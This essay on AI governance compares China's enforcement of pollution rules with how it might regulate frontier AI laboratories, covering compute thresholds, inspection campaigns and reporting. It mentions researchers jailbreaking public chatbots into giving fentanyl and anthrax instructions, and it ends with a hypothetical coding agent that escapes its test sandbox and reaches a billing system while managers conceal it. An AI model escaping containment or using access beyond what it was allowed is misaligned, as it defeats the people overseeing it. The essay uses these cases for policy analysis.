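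This resembles the way the environment ministry once calculated sulphur dioxide from the coal a plant burned, and has similar weaknesses. The figure measures an input rather than what the model can do, and the operator can understate it. If the laboratory reported two separate 30-day runs, each would come to about 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations and need no licence. *Local Detours* describes a hypothetical laboratory that trains several models below such a limit, partly on grey-market chips, and then merges them into a much more capable system. Merging is unlikely to work so well, but the example shows why a regulator would need records from the data centre as well as the developer's account.

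Models that the public can use offer a better check, because outsiders can test them without permission. In about five minutes, Colville and his colleagues got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to produce instructions for making fentanyl and anthrax, among other things, with a trick that people had used on ChatGPT three years earlier. The tests were informal, and newer models have since replaced both systems, but the developers could not prevent or edit the results, just as power stations could not alter NASA's satellite readings.

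Outsiders cannot run such a test on a model that a state laboratory keeps to itself, and the 2023 measures on generative AI do not cover that model. Zhang cites Robin Li, the founder of Baidu, who said that Chinese developers had introduced 238 large language models by January 2024 but that only about 40 had regulatory approval. Most of the others were not necessarily illegal, since many probably served businesses or stayed inside the company that built them and so needed no approval.

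Party organisations inside companies might partly make up for weak outside enforcement. According to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Chinese law requires private firms to maintain one, which gives the state a direct view of the technology they are developing. State firms have Party committees too, but the pollution record gives little reason to expect them to report breaches. At Baotou Aluminum, for example, the Party chief was also the executive director, so any report of a breach would have been about the chief's own management.

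### When the inspectors go home

Chinese regulators already enforce AI rules partly through campaigns. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* describes the 2026 campaign as the latest in an annual series. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific Region* lists enforcement campaigns that several ministries and their local offices launched within a few weeks, covering generative AI, fraud, mobile apps and facial recognition. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) compares the EU, China and the United States, and finds China's requirements perhaps the most onerous on paper but relatively lax in practice until officials see something destabilising.

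Zhang describes a longer cycle, which The Decoder summarises as a relaxed phase, a sudden strict one and another relaxed one. For example, Alibaba and Tencent expanded freely before they faced antitrust penalties from 2020. The rebound that Karplus and Wu measured at power stations happened because the inspectors had moved to another province, whereas in Zhang's cycle the regulators themselves ease off.

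Some AI rules should remain effective after an enforcement campaign ends. A chatbot provider has little reason to remove its political filter, because any official can check it from a phone at any time. Registration before launch is also a permanent requirement, like the ultra-low emission standards that brought lasting cuts in sulphur dioxide. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* reports that 546 AI models had been registered by March 2024, about seventy of them large language models.

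Other safeguards are more like scrubbers. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes staff and delays the launch. Restricting what an AI agent can reach on a network makes the agent less useful to engineers. A laboratory could adopt both for an inspection and drop them the following week, and nobody outside would see a difference.

Relapse after an inspection could also do more harm in AI, because the main danger is a rare accident rather than steady pollution. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory has a 1% chance of a serious accident in any month without safeguards and 0.1% with them. An inspection team visits for one month in sixty, and the laboratory uses the safeguards only during that month.

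| Safeguards used | Chance of at least one serious accident in five years |
|---|---|
| Always | 5.8% |
| Only during the inspection | 44.8% |
| Never | 45.3% |

A power station that runs its scrubber for a month keeps a month's sulphur out of the air, whereas the laboratory has lowered its five-year risk by only half a percentage point.

### Who would notice the harm

Residents helped enforce pollution rules when they could see or smell a problem and someone in authority had reason to respond. AI harms also vary in visibility.

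Road accidents are easy to notice. OECD's *China Delays Mass Production of Self-Driving Cars After Fatal AI Crash* (2025), an incident database entry with a machine-written summary, reports that regulators delayed mass production of self-driving cars after a crash killed several people. Two carmakers received limited approval for further testing. Colville describes how a test vehicle from Hello Auto, a bicycle-hire company's self-driving venture, ran over two pedestrians in a Hunan city. An industry insider told Chinese media that the six-month-old venture could not have gathered enough road data to drive safely.

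In *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), written for China Daily Global, Zhang Linghan counts this responsiveness as a strength. She says Chinese regulators have intervened when a technology began to cause tangible social concern, instead of regulating AI in the abstract. That approach suits deepfakes and reckless car testing but not a laboratory accident, because a stolen model or an agent that has copied itself to an outside server may cause no public concern until it is too late to contain.

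People who notice harm may not get it corrected. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on how societies steer AI, found that its Chinese sources documented official mandates more fully than cases in which an individual's challenge led to a reasoned reply and a correction. Such corrections may still happen without researchers recording them. In a laboratory, the engineers are best placed to complain, but they depend on it for their jobs.

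### Where central control could help

Beijing has far fewer AI developers to watch than polluters. The automatic monitoring system covered 24,620 plants in 2020, while at most a few dozen organisations are likely to train China's strongest models. Stationing five permanent inspectors at each of 25 laboratories would take 125 people, about a fifth of SASAC's staff in 2018. Permanently supervising every power station would have been much harder, and local governments would have resented it more.

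China's leaders also have reason to fear an AI disaster. A contributor to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that the Party should want its AI companies to write safety policies like those of Western developers, because the policies cost little and a global catastrophe would hurt Chinese people and threaten their rulers. This is a reasonable argument about what the leaders should want. But they also had reason to want clean air in 2013, when they were breathing Beijing's pollution, and that did not affect what Linshan's station manager did until somebody turned it into targets, readings and penalties.

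They may be able to do that for AI. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) finds that few Chinese rules specifically address the most advanced models, but that regulators have built significant capacity by supervising systems from recommendation algorithms to the models of DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Civil nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent in *Local Detours*. The essay calls its regulation a success by most accounts, although both Chinese bodies involved sit inside Party-led ministries. It credits competence, transparency and oversight, including inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Those inspections mainly check what happens to nuclear material, so they are weaker evidence of how safely operators run the reactors. Still, China's nuclear operators are large state groups, and a reactor resembles an advanced AI laboratory more than a paper mill does,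 because there are few reactors and one accident could be catastrophic.

Evidence from coal mining in the early 2000s also suggests that state ownership is not itself the problem, since the most dangerous mines appear to have been private. More than 6,000 Chinese miners died in 2003, according to official figures. A hearing record from the U.S. Congress (2005) includes the assessment that the Chinese government had some control over safety in large state-owned mines but virtually none over small private mines, where most fatal accidents happened. CECC's *Media Summary Coal Mine Disasters in China*, from a US congressional commission on China, reports that most observers shared this view even after the explosion at the Chenjiashan mine. Both sources come from the US Congress, so they may not be independent.

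Neither gives deaths per tonne of coal by type of owner, which is needed to show that state mines were safer. If small mines dug 40% of the coal and had 70% of the deaths, their death rate would be 3.5 times that of the state mines, but if they dug 70% of the coal, the rates would be equal. The true gap is probably larger than recorded deaths suggest, because mine owners and local officials used to cover up disasters, which must have been easier at a village pit than at a large state mine.

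China Labour Bulletin's *Bone and Blood*, a report by a labour rights group in Hong Kong, blames collusion between mine owners and local officials for defeating Beijing's safety measures. Small mines evaded these measures because they were far from Beijing and had close ties to the county head. By that reasoning, a central state firm's AI laboratory might be easier to control than a private one that a local mayor has reason to protect. But the central government wanted fewer mining deaths, which are easy to count. It also wanted less sulphur pollution, and central power companies still neglected their scrubbers because nobody who mattered to their managers was measuring emissions.

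### When the project belongs to the centre

Inspection teams get their power from the Party centre, so they are weakest where the centre wants the activity to continue. Their criticism of the National Energy Administration, for example, did not stop central power companies from investing in coal once Beijing prioritised preventing blackouts.

AI could become this kind of exception. Colville notes that the State Council's 2017 AI plan put China's international standing first among AI's benefits, ahead of security and economic growth. *China's AI Policies*, a draft comparison with the United States, describes a state that directs research and infrastructure and channels investment through state firms. In the pollution cases, plant managers and mayors pursued growth against an instruction from Beijing. A state laboratory that skipped a safety test to meet a national deadline could claim that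 Beijing had ordered both the test and the deadline, but that officials checked only the deadline.

The leaders' priorities change. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that policy has moved in cycles between control and growth since 2017, depending on how strong the leaders think China's technology and economy are. If so, enforcement would be loosest when China seems to be falling behind, which is also when developers have most reason to cut corners. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the creation of China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes as a victory for a group of policy advisers who had long warned of catastrophic risks, but notes the tension between their work and a domestic agenda focused on development.

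Beijing might therefore act firmly but late. Zhang sees this pattern in its handling of Covid-19, the 2021 energy crisis and the property market, where delay made the damage very costly or difficult to reverse. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023) makes a similar argument from Chernobyl, which it attributes to failures of simple safety measures that authoritarian mismanagement made worse.

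Late enforcement can still limit the harm from air pollution to some extent. The smoke clears within days of a plant closing, although people who have already breathed it may stay ill. If a developer publishes an AI model for download, Beijing could still punish the developer, but the model would remain available because the developer cannot recall the copies. Open publication is part of Chinese industrial strategy.

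### An imagined inspection of a state laboratory

Suppose a centrally owned telecoms group runs an AI laboratory in Linshan. Its engineers are testing an agent that writes and runs code. In March the agent breaks out of its test environment three times and once reaches the group's billing system. The engineers record the escapes, and their manager tells them to carry on because the group has promised SASAC a launch in June. In September Beijing sends a team to inspect the laboratory for a month, using the procedure it developed for pollution inspections.

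The team would keep its authority because its head would rank at least as high as the group's chair and it would send its report to the Party centre. The laboratory manager could not get rid of the inspectors by phoning head office, as he might with a city regulator.

An inspection of an AI laboratory would have a weaker legal basis than an environmental one. The inspection regulations concern the environment, so Beijing would need a new mandate. The inspectors would also struggle to identify a rule the laboratory had broken. The generative AI measures do not cover an agent that the public never used, and the May 2026 policy on agents has no known penalty. The mandatory standard now in preparation could fill this gap if it covers testing inside a company.

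Staffing would be another weakness, because no AI regulator has a force like the environment ministry's regional inspectors, who supply most members of the environmental teams. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has people with the right skills, but they would be inspecting a competitor.

Even a few days' warning would help the laboratory more than it helps a power station. A station can turn on its scrubber, but its coal delivery records and electricity bills for the previous year remain. The laboratory could pause the test, move the agent to a data centre in another province and delete the logs. Inspectors would need an unaltered copy of the records, held by someone other than the laboratory.

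Suppose the logs survive and contain 5,000 test sessions. If the inspectors read 100 at random, they have about a 6% chance of finding at least one of the three escapes. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 3,200. A scrubber that is off half the time, by contrast, would be off at half of all surprise visits. Software could search the logs faster, but only if the inspectors knew what an escape looked like in them.

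The team would have a better chance if it questioned the engineers one by one and asked for the minutes of the March meeting. Central inspections have been strongest at this kind of work, because interviews and documents can reveal an instruction that no instrument would record. This approach would work as well at an AI laboratory as at a steelworks if the manager had put his decision in writing or one engineer was willing to talk.

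The complaints line would probably fail. Linshan's residents would know nothing about the agent. An engineer might phone, but if the team passed the complaint on for handling, as inspection teams usually do, the telecoms group would receive it and could probably guess who had made it.

If the team did find the escapes, punishment would probably follow, but slowly. If the case went the way the pollution cases did, the laboratory manager might lose his post a year or two later, while the group's chair, who had promised SASAC the June launch, would probably keep his.

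The group would then have to write a rectification plan that names the person responsible, a deadline and someone to confirm the result. For a power station, an official can confirm that a repaired scrubber brings the smoke below 200 milligrams per cubic metre. In its plan, the laboratory might promise stronger isolation for its test environment. To confirm that, an official would need people at least as skilled as the engineers who built the isolation to try to break it, and to try again whenever the agent changed.

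Inspectors might return a year or two later and find the repaired test environment in good order. By then the engineers would probably be testing a more capable agent, perhaps in an environment that the plan did not mention.
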